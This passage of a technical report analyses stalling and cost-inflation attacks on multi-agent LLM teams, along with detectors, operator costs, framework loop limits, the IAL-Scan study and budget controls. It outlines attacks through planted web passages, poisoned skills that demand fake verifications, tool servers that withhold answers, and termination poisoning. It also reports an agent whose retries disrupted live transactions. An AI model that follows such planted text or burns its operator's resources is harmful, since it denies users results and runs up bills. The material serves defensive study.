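SAIGuard tries to intervene before a message reaches its recipient:

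1. The program represents each agent by its role, memory, tools and past interactions.
2. It adds the incoming message to the recipient in a simulated copy of the communication graph.
3. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the team over several rounds.
4. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the result. A large error suggests that the message is unusual.
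5. The program blocks a suspicious message from outside the team, or asks the sending agent to write an internal one again.

An error counts as large if it exceeds the median error in normal runs by more than about 4.4 times the median distance from that median. With a team of eight agents, Shi and colleagues reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 35% to 5%, compared with 17% for the best competing detector. The accuracy of the teams' work rose from 64% to 90%.

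SAIGuard might flag a request to copy a message as unusual, since normal runs contain few such requests. But its response could create another loop if nothing limits rewriting. A blocked agent that still has the planted text in its context may produce another copy when the program asks it to write the message again.

INFA-Guard also uses the communication graph, and its detector takes a measurement that could help against stalling. For each agent, it calculates the difference between numerical representations of its latest and previous replies, which is zero if the agent repeats itself exactly. However, the detector was trained on other attacks, so it may not treat a zero difference as a warning sign. INFA-Guard defines an infected agent as one that resists an attack at first and later succumbs. In most of its tests, succumbing means giving a wrong answer, whereas a blocked agent may give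 no answer at all.

The published tests of these systems cover attacks that produce wrong answers, misuse tools, poison memories or alter messages, but not attacks that stall the team. Nobody appears to have tested any other graph-based detector on a stalling attack either. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025), which proposes one such detector, doesn't mention stalling in its three categories of existing attacks. *SentinelAgent* (2025) may be better suited to the problem, because it looks for anomalies in whole paths through the graph as well as in single agents and links. A task that keeps returning to the same two agents would show up as an unusual path.

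A defence that works against hijacking may not work against stalling. Hagag and colleagues compared four defences in ORBIT, and none worked against every kind of attack they tried. Two defences that checked each action reduced the success of a compromised agent by 60 percentage points on coding tasks but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. Like collusion, a stall can consist of actions that each look acceptable. ORBIT's built-in attacks don't include stalling, but researchers can add their own, so they should be able to compare directly how well these defences handle it.

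## What does a stalled team cost its operator?

The model provider's bill is the easiest harm from a stall to measure, but it may not be the largest. A stall affects different people in different ways. While the flood-defence team is stuck, a user waits for the page, someone has to find out what went wrong, and other programs may lose access to the model.

| Cost | How a stall causes it | Who pays |
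|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Agents keep calling the model | Whoever holds the account with the model provider |
| Delay | The result comes late or never | The user waiting for it |
| Shared capacity | The team uses up a rate limit or slows down a server | Everyone else on the same account or server |
| Repeated actions | Agents send the same email or change the same record again | The people who get the emails or rely on the records |
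| Lost work | The run ends without a usable result | The user, and the operator who paid for the run |
| Staff time | Someone reads the logs, cleans up and restarts the team | The operator |

Many software companies charge customers a flat subscription and pay the model provider themselves, so the account holder isn't always the person who gave the agents their task. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *OverServe*, where the attacker is a customer who pays the normal fee while the company pays for every extra call. An operator that runs a model on its own servers gets no token bill, but it pays for electricity and for machines that can't do other work during an attack.

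A stall rarely causes all six harms at once. The refusal in the four-stage pipeline saved tokens but left the operator without the page. When a loop eventually produces a good page, the operator gets the page but pays for the extra tokens.

### Costs that don't appear on the bill

Delay can be severe even when the agent finishes its task. In one OverServe test, an agent had to summarise a log from the command line, which normally took about half a minute or less. Under attack, three of the four models ran for about 20 minutes, until a time limit stopped them.

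Providers limit how many requests or tokens an account may use per minute. If the flood-defence team shares an account with the town's customer-service assistant, a loop in the team can leave the assistant with no capacity. On a private server the effect is more gradual. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports that a harmless workload running alongside the attacked agents on a machine with eight graphics processors lost between 35% and 66% of its speed, depending on the model. The attacks raised peak use of the memory in which the processors keep the text they are working on from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%.

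In the same experiments, energy use rose to as much as 561 times its normal level, from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. That much electricity costs about 47 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator that runs its own servers probably loses more from slower service to its other users.

The harm from repeated actions depends on what the agents can do. An agent that only reads web pages can reread them without harming anyone, but one that sends emails or places orders may do so many times. Churchill (2026), in *One null value*, a post for the AI company Workloft, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company encountered a corrupted value, and the tool it used to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and disrupted live business transactions, even though nobody had attacked it.

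An attack can raise the operator's bill and also prevent the work from being completed. In the most demanding version of the *Clawdrain* attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context, the program had to compress the history to continue, and the agent never returned the expected result. The request cost $1.01 at list prices, against 19 cents for a normal one, and the user would have had to pay again for another attempt.

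None of these studies measured staff time. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends two hours reading the logs, that adds $200. For a small team, that may well exceed the token bill.

### Why does a shared transcript make the bill grow so fast?

Suppose n agents write to one transcript, and each adds an m-token message every round. Each agent also has a fixed context of c tokens containing its instructions and the task.

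1. At the start of round t, the transcript contains n messages from each of the t − 1 earlier rounds, so it is nm(t − 1) tokens long.
2. Each agent reads its fixed context and the whole transcript, which makes c + nm(t − 1) tokens.
3. All n agents do this, so the round uses nc + n²m(t − 1) input tokens.
4. Over T rounds, the numbers from 0 to T − 1 add up to T(T − 1)/2. The total is therefore

nTc + n²mT(T − 1)/2.

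The number of rounds is squared because the agents reread every message in every later round. The number of agents is squared because each agent both lengthens the transcript and rereads it. The formula assumes all agents in a round write at the same time. If they take turns and also read the current round's messages, the total rises slightly.

With six agents, a fixed context of 2,000 tokens and messages of 100 tokens, 20 rounds use

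6 × 20 × 2,000 + 36 × 100 × 190 = 924,000 input tokens.

A hundred rounds use 19.02 million tokens, almost 21 times as many as 20 rounds use. Doubling the team to twelve agents would raise the hundred-round total to 73.68 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

The table prices both runs at GPT-6 Astra's list prices.

| Rounds | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with ideal caching |
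|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 924,000 | 12,000 | $9.84 | about $2.25 |
| 100 | 19.02 million | 60,000 | $193.20 | about $25 |

The cost of a single stalled team of this size is modest for a company, but an operator who expected to pay a few cents for a page will notice $193. The hundred-round run would cost less than $2 on the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, even without caching.

The communication graph also affects the total. If agents read only their own messages and those of their direct neighbours, the factor n² becomes n + 2L, where L is the number of two-way links. A chain or a star of six agents has five links, so the factor falls from 36 to 16. The hundred-round run then uses 9.12 million input tokens, a little less than half the figure for the shared transcript. The total still grows with the square of the number of rounds, because each agent keeps its own growing history.

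### How do caching, full contexts and parallel runs change the bill?

In the example, an agent's input in each round is its input from the previous round plus 600 new tokens. With prompt caching, the operator pays the full rate for the new tokens and a tenth of that rate for the old ones. Over a hundred rounds, the six agents send about 368,000 new tokens and 18.65 million old ones, so caching cuts the bill by almost nine-tenths. The number of old tokens still grows with the square of the number of rounds.

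The figures with caching assume it works every time and leave out any surcharge for writing to the cache. Caches expire and usually require the beginning of the input to stay exactly the same. A program that puts the current time at the top of each prompt would lose the discount.

Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output either. If a model produced 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each message, the 600 messages in a hundred rounds would add $30, more than everything else in the cached run combined. An attack that makes agents produce more reasoning can therefore cost the operator more than one that lengthens their input.

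Removing old text might save more. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Billable State* on twelve tasks with two providers, taking caching into account. Keeping every earlier tool result cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising the results, but deletion made the agents fail most tasks that depended on them.

Context limits eventually stop the quadratic growth. If a model accepts at most 200,000 tokens at a time, the example team reaches that limit in round 331. By then it has cost about $2,000 without caching, or about $220 with it. After that, the program has to shorten or drop older messages, so the input for each further round costs at most $12 at the full rate. Shortening might remove the planted text and end the stall, but it might also remove the task, which may have happened in the failed Clawdrain run.

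A modest bill can become a serious one when many runs stall at once. If a thousand users ask for briefings that lead their teams to the same planted page, and each team loops for 20 rounds, the operator pays $9,840 without caching or about $2,250 with it. Parallel runs also reach rate limits sooner. In its hundredth round, the example team sends about 368,000 input tokens. At two rounds a minute, that team alone would use almost three-quarters of a limit of a million tokens per minute, if the provider counts cached tokens towards it.

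### How much can tools and skills waste?

The four best-documented attacks that raise an operator's costs work through tools or skills rather than messages between agents. Each makes the extra work look like part of the task. The main multiples reported for these attacks measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is worst.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker controls a tool server that withholds its answer until the agent has called it several times with long filler text in each call. The agent has to write the filler, so the operator pays the higher output rate for it.

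The study's headline factor of 658 compares output tokens with and without the attack. On one of the two test sets, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per query, and 57,255 under attack. At Astra's output rate, those 57,255 tokens would cost $2.86. The factor is so large mainly because the normal run is so short. The model with the smallest factor, 66, wrote even more under attack, about 85,000 tokens, but it also wrote far more in its normal runs.

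The attack prolonged the run but the agent still solved the task in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and test set. Without an attack, the agents solved 84% to 100%. The researchers chose queries that needed only one tool. The attack would probably multiply token use by less on longer jobs, because their normal runs already use more tokens.

*Clawdrain* applied a similar idea to a working installation of OpenClaw. A poisoned skill tells the agent that a data provider requires a verification in several stages, and a script releases the real answer only after the last one. The researchers compared the attack with an ordinary request on three models:

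| Model | Normal request | Most expensive attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 |

Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to generate much of the filler, but the attack still cost money because the model had to reread its context at every stage. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, while its input reached 218,697. The three models used 2.7 to 16.4 times the normal amount of input.

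These prices ignore caching, so the paper calls them upper bounds. More than 90% of the input in the most expensive attacks came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, as they do on Astra, the failed Claude run would have cost about 21 cents instead of $1.01. The cost of the normal request would also have dropped, to about 5 cents, so the attack would still have more than quadrupled the cost.

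The token counts also differ between versions of the study. Zhang and colleagues cite the March version, which reported token use at six to seven times the normal level, and about nine times in a run that failed. The revised version used different models and settings, so neither range reliably predicts token use in another installation.

*SkillBloat* tested coding agents on 50 skills, each with one task. An attacking model rewrote each skill to require extra reports, repeated checks or retries after made-up errors. One very simple task cost $5.41 under attack, with the agent running 28 commands instead of three and making ten file edits instead of none. The largest cost increase for any task was to 76 times the normal amount.

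On average, the attacks raised token use by a factor of 5.4 to 10.1, depending on the agent and model. These averages include only the best attack for each task, chosen from about twenty attempts. Total dollar costs rose less. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the average factor was 6.0, but the total cost of all the tasks rose from $133 to $464, a factor of 3.5. This is probably because the largest increases were on cheap tasks, which contribute little to the total.

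The attacker also pays to rehearse. If none of the twenty attempts in the $5.41 example cost more than the winning one, they cost at most about $108, plus the fees for the attacking model. The finished skill adds $5.20 to each run, so it would have to run about 21 times before the victims lost more than $108. A popular skill could plausibly run that often. When the researchers gave ten poisoned skills new inputs, the skills kept 92% of their multiple on average.

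In *OverServe*, the attacker supplies a tool that accurately reports whether a background process, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the process has finished before stopping. If other users keep changing the directory, the process never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

In one test, the agent had to create a channel and post a message. It normally made five tool calls but made 200 under attack, 40 times as many. The experiment allowed 200 rounds of work, so the limit determined that multiple. In a similar test with a lower limit, the directory stopped changing after ten updates, and the agent finished on its own after 37 calls. The largest multiple was 94, for an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 that sent an application about 2,700 requests instead of 29.

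Yu and colleagues simulated the background processes and reported selected tasks, in several cases using the largest count they had recorded. In a separate comparison, they found that the median attacked run used 8.7 times as many tokens as a normal one, but only 1.6 times as many on an estimate that counts repeated input once. Cached tokens are cheap but not free, so the operator's bill should rise by a factor between these two.

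In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues used tools that returned padded results and prompted further calls. The median attack session cost 72 cents at list prices and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. Their headline multiple of 14,293 is the ratio of all the input in a session to the input to its first call. It is a poor guide to dollar cost because the sessions began with a trigger of only two to ten tokens.

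### What would a team change?

The victim in each of these experiments was a single agent. Nobody appears to have published comparable costs for a team, which could be higher or lower.

The operator would pay more if the wasted tokens entered a shared transcript. Suppose the researcher in a six-agent team calls a poisoned tool and quotes 1,000 tokens of its output in round 5 of 20. All six agents read those tokens in each of the remaining 15 rounds, which adds 90,000 input tokens, or 90 cents at the full rate. A single agent rereading them over the same rounds would add only 15 cents. The team would avoid almost all of this extra cost if the researcher shared only a short summary.

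Delegation can also multiply the cost. If a planner gives five researchers the same tool, the operator may pay for five prolonged runs at once. If the planner replaces a slow researcher, the replacement may call the same tool and get stuck too. Agents that wait use no tokens, but a planner that keeps asking whether the researcher has finished is much like the agent in *OverServe*, because every check is a model call in which the planner rereads its context.

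But a team also has more places where the waste could end. A planner might accept partial results, or an agent on another model might ignore the false verification. LoopTrap's multiples varied widely between models, so a team that mixes models might escape an attack that traps one of them. Without measurements of teams, multiplying a single-agent result by the number of agents doesn't give a reliable forecast.

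### Runaway bills without an attacker

The bills that people have reported from ordinary use come from accidents. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, describes one in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). Before leaving for two weeks in Europe, he asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent ran on a computer at home, where it reviewed the same data over and over. He had a poor connection and didn't check on it.

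Albergotti had let Codex automatically buy more credit, $5 at a time, with no limit. On some days OpenAI charged him more than 20 times. The charges came to just under $500, and he got no refund. He also spent time relaying messages between Codex and OpenAI's support chatbot, a small example of the staff time a loop takes up.

Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was similarly surprised when a weekend of coding with Claude cost him $1,000, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, which draws on an interview in Fortune. His account topped up automatically in steps of $1,000, so the agent may have used less than that when he was charged. Jenkins blamed agents that drifted from their task, which they can do without looping.

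*Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents that overran their budgets between 2023 and 2026. Each is backed by a public bug report, and some give the loss in dollars. According to the paper, a single retry loop can spend thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The failures occurred across many agent frameworks, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often they happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many losses went unreported.

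Long loops aren't always expensive. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* used roughly 60,000 tokens in a long conversation, which would have cost only $3 even if all of them had been output tokens at Astra's price. The cost of a loop depends on how much text each call carries and how quickly the calls follow each other, so a slow exchange of short messages is cheap.

An operator can't tell from a bill whether an attacker caused it. When Albergotti asked Codex what had happened, Codex said the agent had taken his prompt "too literally". That may be true, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. To rule out an attack, someone would have to check what the agent had read before the repetition began.

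In many companies, nobody is well placed to trace a higher bill to an attack. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams seldom watch cloud bills and finance departments seldom review prompts. If a stalling attack only raised the bill, accountants would notice the increase, but they would have no reason to suspect that a web page caused it.

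## Why do built-in loop limits often fail to stop a loop?

Agent frameworks come with loop limits, which are fixed caps that code enforces whatever the model decides. Each limit stops only the loop it counts, and a team of agents has several loops, often one inside another. OpenAI's cap of ten consecutive tool calls ended the attempted loop in Rehberger's early trial on ChatGPT, but that trial had only one model and one loop. Developers also leave limits out, or raise them after a legitimate job reaches one.

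### What does each limit count?

LangGraph represents a team as a graph. Its nodes are functions, which may call a model, and its edges determine which node runs next. The graph runs in super-steps. Nodes that run at the same time share a super-step, and nodes that run in sequence use one each. LangChain's *Graph API overview* for JavaScript gives a default limit of 25 super-steps per run, and *recursion_limit*, a reference page for the company's Python library, gives the same number.

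The loop limits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits count turns. In OpenAI's kit, turns taken by a second agent after a handoff count towards the same limit. Anthropic's kit counts each turn with tool calls, plus one for the final reply.

| Framework | Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit`, 25 by default | Super-steps in one run | The run ends with an error |
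| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Turns in one run, including those after a handoff | The run ends with an error, unless the developer has supplied a fallback answer |
| Anthropic's kit | `max_turns`, off by default | Turns with tool calls, plus the final reply | The run ends with an error result and no final reply |

Hou and colleagues describe the equivalents in three other frameworks. LangChain's AgentExecutor has `max_iterations`, and LangChain warns that turning it off may cause infinite loops. CrewAI has `max_iter`. AutoGen lets the developer set termination conditions, which can cap the number of turns or end a conversation when a message passes some test.

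A default loop limit can change when a developer updates the software, so setting the limit explicitly is safer. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain==1.2.14* lists a new recursion limit for `create_agent`, a LangChain function that builds a ready-made agent.

What a loop limit counts matters as much as how high it is set. In a forum post, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer with a limit of 50 reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching it. Counting super-steps instead of individual calls would explain this. If each model call took one super-step, and all the tools it requested ran together in the next, the run used about 33 super-steps.

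A limit on super-steps therefore restricts how long a team's run can get but not how many agents work at once. If each agent calls the model once per super-step, six agents that take turns can make 25 model calls within the default limit, while six that work in parallel can make 150. LangGraph also lets a node start another node once for every item in a list, and the list's length can depend on what happens during the run. If a planted passage caused the planner to split its request into 200 questions, the program could start 200 researchers in a single super-step.

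### What is left when a limit stops the run?

A limit that works can still leave the user without the result. In Anthropic's example of an agent that fixes failing tests, a limit of two turns would stop the agent after it had read the files but before it edited the code. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's kit complained that they could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result after the agent reached the limit, although some of the work seemed complete.

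To prepare for this, developers using OpenAI's kit can supply a function that returns a fallback answer, such as a request to narrow the task. An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return what it has before they run out. Without such a measure, an attacker who drives the flood-defence team into its limit still prevents it from writing the page, and the limit only reduces the cost of the failed run.

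### How do limits get loosened?

Ordinary jobs run into loop limits too. LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* lists an infinite loop, such as two nodes that each lead to the other, as the typical cause of the error. For complex graphs that reach the default limit naturally, the page recommends a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example.

A limit that high may be right for a large job, but it is 40 times the default. A stall could cost far more than 40 times as much, because agents reread a growing history. The error also looks the same whether the graph is complex or a planted passage has kept it running, so a developer who raises the limit without reading the log may be letting an attack run longer.

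A limit that someone has set may also have no effect. In the LangChain forum post *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf described a limit of 100 that worked locally but not on LangChain's hosting service, where the run still stopped at 25. That limit was stricter than intended, but LangChain's Deep Agents Code can apply a looser one. It rejects any limit below 25 because a lower one would break valid runs. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, the program then falls back on the next setting or the default, so an operator who asks for a limit of ten gets at least 25. The only way to be sure which limit applies is to run a deliberate loop on the deployed system and see where it stops.

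### Which loop does the limit cover?

Hou and colleagues judge a limit by its bound coverage, meaning whether it applies to the path that repeats. Suppose the flood-defence team's researcher may take 25 steps each time the planner calls it. The researcher opens a page with a planted passage, takes eight steps, and reports that the findings still need confirmation. The planner calls it again, and its step count resets to zero. After a hundred calls, the researcher has taken 800 steps without exceeding its limit, because nothing limits how many times the planner can call it.

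Limiting only the planner can also fail. If the planner is limited to ten requests but the researcher has no limit, the first request may never finish. In LangGraph, a node that keeps calling a model within its own code uses only one super-step, so the recursion limit doesn't stop it.

In OpenAI's kit, `max_turns` applies to one run at a time. It stops two agents that hand a task back and forth within a run, because both agents' turns count toward the same limit. It would not stop them if the developer wrote an outer program that started a new run for each agent, because the count would start over with each run.

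A stop condition that depends on what the model writes doesn't limit how long a loop can run. Suppose an AutoGen conversation ends when an agent writes "approved". A blocked agent never writes the word, and a reviewer misled by termination poisoning may withhold it. The conversation might also end too early, before anyone has written the page, if the researcher quotes a planted passage that contains the word.

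### How do valid limits multiply?

Even a team whose every loop has a working limit can run for a very long time. Suppose the program makes up to three attempts at a task. Each attempt allows ten rounds of discussion among six agents, and each agent may take 25 steps per round. With one model call per step, the limits allow

3 × 10 × 6 × 25 = 4,500 model calls.

If the setting means three retries after a first attempt, the total is 6,000.

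A normal run might succeed on the first attempt, in two rounds, with four steps per agent, for a total of 48 calls. Each limit looks sensible on its own, since it allows three times the normal attempts, five times the rounds or about six times the steps. But the limits multiply, so together they allow almost 94 times the normal number of calls.

The retries a program allows can make matters worse if it treats a run that has reached its round limit as an ordinary failure. After 1,500 calls, it restarts the whole discussion, and the agents may open the same planted page again. On a smaller scale, the user who lost the output in OpenAI's kit had caught the error, allowed one more round of tool calls, and got the same error again.

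Delegation can multiply the number of model calls that a per-agent step limit allows. If an agent may take 25 steps, and each step may start a subagent with its own 25 steps, the subagents can make 625 model calls. If those subagents can delegate in the same way, the third level can add 15,625. A single budget for the whole run avoids this because every agent draws on the same total.

### How does IAL-Scan look for missing limits?

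In a July 2026 study, Hou and colleagues searched real projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads source code without running it and supports eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

1. It translates each project into a common format that records loops, calls to models and tools, changes to stored data, exits and limits. A turn limit in one framework and an iteration limit in another become the same kind of entry.
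2. It builds a graph of how these parts lead to each other. The graph includes links that exist only through the framework, such as a handoff or a tool that a developer registers in one file and the program calls from another.
3. It finds every group of parts that can lead back to itself. At this stage it ignores exits and limits.
4. It keeps a group only if the application can reach it and if it repeats actions by agents, costly calls or additions to stored data. It drops ordinary loops, such as code that reads a list page by page.
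5. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
6. It checks whether an effective limit covers the repeating path.

GPT-5.5 then filters the remaining candidates. It can only remove candidates, and only for reasons the code supports. Two researchers independently review the rest.

The sample contained 6,549 Python projects from GitHub with at least one star, totaling about 33 million lines of code. It excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports. The reviewers confirmed 68 of those reports (91.9%) as failures, in 47 projects.

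| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

In 65 of the 68 cases, the reviewers judged that the loop could use up the operator's budget for model calls. In 19 cases, the growing history could also fill the model's context.

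LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the failures. The paper doesn't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so their share may simply reflect their popularity. The 23 failures in LangGraph are surprising because LangGraph has a default limit, and IAL-Scan normally counts a framework's default as effective. Loops inside a single node would explain some of them, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 23 the default would have stopped.

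A limit can be hard to find. In each of the six false alarms, the tool missed a limit that was set somewhere it didn't recognise, such as in a counter outside the loop or in a default setting.

### A loop inside a model call

One of the confirmed failures is in bisheng, an open-source project that includes code for calling models from the company Moonshot. The code works like this:

1. The program sends the message history to the model.
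2. The model's reply includes a finish reason, a short label for why it stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that it wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the program adds the model's reply and a tool message to the history.
4. If the finish reason is missing or is "tool_calls", the program returns to the first step with the longer history.

The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, but nothing limits the number of searches or the time they take. Termination poisoning that called for another search each time might keep the loop going, though Hou and colleagues did not try such an attack.

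The code also mishandles requests for any other tool. It exits the inner loop over the requested tools, but the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop continues. If the model requested only that tool, the history hasn't changed, and the program sends the model the same input again. This could start a loop by accident, without any planted text.

A limit on the agent's iterations might not stop the loop, because the loop runs inside a wrapper that other code calls as if it were a single model. If an agent built on this wrapper were limited to ten iterations, one iteration could still contain hundreds of real model calls. The wrapper's main function has a check named for a model limit, but that function runs once, before the loop begins.

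Two other programs can loop while trying to correct the model's output. LiteRAG asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept, with no limit on attempts. NVIDIA's AI Virtual Assistant keeps calling the model while it returns neither text nor a tool request, each time adding a message that asks for a real reply. This loop would be harder to exploit than bisheng's, because the attacker would have to make the model return nothing repeatedly. The loop appears to run inside a LangGraph node. If so, all its calls happen within one super-step, and LangGraph's default limit of 25 super-steps doesn't restrict them.

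### How common are missing limits?

The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of the 6,549 sampled. The most relevant result for teams is that 13 projects contained a total of 14 conversations among several agents with no turn limit. The share of vulnerable teams could be much higher than 0.7%, because many of the sampled projects may contain only a single agent. The paper doesn't report how many contain teams.

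IAL-Scan missed at least seven real failures, some of them conversations without an effective turn limit. Reviewers found these among the extra alerts produced when Hou and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex examine the 264 projects with candidates and had GPT-5.5 read many of their files one by one. They used neither method on the other 6,285 projects. The paper also counts as false alarms the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 removed, but it describes no human review of them.

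Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, and the file-by-file method found 23. This comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 include only failures that IAL-Scan had reported. Codex also ran into a time or error limit in 75 of the projects. IAL-Scan used about 4,200 tokens per project, compared with 142,000 for Codex.

IAL-Scan's results vary between runs because of the GPT-5.5 filter. In three identical runs, it reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, which makes it hard to judge how much the check for bound coverage contributes. Without that check, the tool found 60 of the failures and raised 10 false alarms instead of 6, but the complete tool also found only 60 in its third run. The value of modelling the frameworks is much clearer, because false alarms rose from 6 to 215 without it.

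A confirmed failure is a weakness in the code and doesn't mean that anyone attacked the project or received a large bill. The reviewers worked from the source code, and the paper reports no test in which they triggered a loop. Some loops may need such unusual model behaviour that they never run for long. However, Hou and colleagues cite public reports of loops in real use, including one from 2024 about delegation in CrewAI.

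The count also omits loops that can be detected only from the meaning of what the agents write. A writer agent and a reviewer agent with a limit of ten drafts would therefore pass, even if a passage planted by an attacker made all ten drafts useless.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks carry a default budget along the whole repeating path and report any loop the budget doesn't cover. LangGraph could report such loops when it checks a graph's structure before the first run, since it already checks for problems such as unconnected nodes. The two-node loop on its troubleshooting page appears to pass that check, and the developer gets an error only after the graph has used up its allowed steps.

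## Which budgets, timeouts and recovery rules contain a stall?

A loop limit that covers the right path stops the spending, but the user still has no page. So an operator needs some controls that end a stall early and others that recover the task afterwards. The table shows how each control can affect the three outcomes of a stalling attack.

| Control | The work stops | The work continues without progress | The work finishes at excessive cost |
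|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock timeout | Ends a silent wait | Ends the run at the deadline | Limits the cost loosely |
| Token budget for the whole run | No effect | Caps the bill | Caps the bill, but may cut off the result |
| Forwarding limit | No effect on a refusal | Limits how far a blocking message spreads | No effect |
| Removal of repeated messages | No effect on a refusal | Stops exact copies | Little effect |
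| No-progress check outside the agents | Notices a missing result | Ends the run early | Helps only if it also tracks cost |
| Isolation of a suspect agent | May make it worse | Removes one source of the loop | Removes one wasteful agent |
| Restart from a clean checkpoint | May rescue the task | May rescue the task | Seldom worthwhile |

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends several of these controls, including timeouts, user quotas and limits on queued and total actions. It gives no thresholds, and most of its scenarios involve an outsider who floods a model with requests or sends very demanding ones. A per-user quota wouldn't catch a stall that starts from one permitted request. OWASP's advice to maintain partial service under heavy load is more useful here, since a team that reaches its limit could return the findings it has already verified. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top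 10* reports that unbounded consumption moved from tenth on the 2025 list to sixth on the 2026 list.

### Timeouts

A wall-clock timeout ends a run after a fixed time, whatever the agents are doing. It can end a wait for an approval that never comes, which a token budget can't do because waiting uses no tokens.

A deadline limits spending only loosely. Each run in the *Bounded Autonomy* experiments had a deadline of 2,100 seconds (35 minutes). At two rounds a minute, the six agents in the earlier cost example could complete 70 rounds in that time and spend about $97 without caching.

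An attacker who controls a server can stall the team by answering each call just before the timeout. The same experiments allowed 120 seconds for each tool call. If the server always answered after 119 seconds, 17 calls would take up almost 34 of the run's 35 minutes, and the run would end with little done and hardly any tokens spent.

A timeout should also cancel the work that timed out. If the planner's program only stops waiting for a researcher, the researcher may keep calling the model.

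### One budget for the whole run

A token budget for the whole run provides the bound coverage that Hou and colleagues look for if the program checks the budget before every model call.

The program has to reserve tokens before each call. Suppose 50,000 tokens remain and six agents check the balance at the same moment, each before a call that will use 30,000. All six pass the check, and the team uses 180,000 tokens.

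In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler spending cap, which blocks the next call once the total has passed the limit. In constructed test cases with one agent, spending exceeded a 10-cent limit by at most half a cent. A team with six calls in progress could overshoot by the cost of all six. Zhang and colleagues also propose that users and developers should be able to tighten a budget set at a higher level but never loosen it.

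An attacker can still waste whatever a budget allows. *Beyond Max Tokens* tested token caps and limits on tool calls against the tool server that withholds its answer. Even under tight limits, the attack still succeeded on most models, which the study defines as making the agent carry out long, repeated calls while still solving the task. The attack used as much of the allowance as it could. If an operator sets the budget at ten times normal usage, such an attacker can waste nine times normal usage on every run.

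A tight budget has the opposite weakness, because an attacker needs less effort to reach it and deny the user the service.

### How often do limits stop honest work?

Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that a program checks before each model call: prompt size, prompt growth rate, number of tool calls and spending. They replayed 41 recorded attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the limits ended all 123 replays. The replays show when a limit would have stopped each attack. They can't show whether an agent could finish a real job under these limits, because the recorded sessions started from only a two- to ten-token attack trigger.

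The growth limit usually acted first. At the moderate setting, it triggers when the prompt grows between calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than 2,000 tokens if that growth is over three times the size of the first prompt. It raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 honest runs. However, a short blocking message would probably escape it. In the example with six agents and a shared transcript, each prompt grows by only 600 tokens per round.

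The other limits disrupted honest work more. The moderate setting allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls, and it interrupted all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When the researchers made this limit depend on how fast the retained history grew, it interrupted none of the 60, though the spending cap still stopped seven.

They next tried a budget that grows with progress. An agent starts with 10 cents, and the program releases more, up to 13 and then 16 cents, when it has verified that the agent has reached a milestone. The agent's own claims of progress don't count. They compared this with a fixed cap of 10 cents on 24 tasks, using the model Mistral Small 4 and no attacks:

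| Budget | Tasks completed | Stopped before completion | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 cents | 13 of 24 | 9 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 cents, rising to 16 with verified progress | 22 of 24 | 0 | 11.3 cents |

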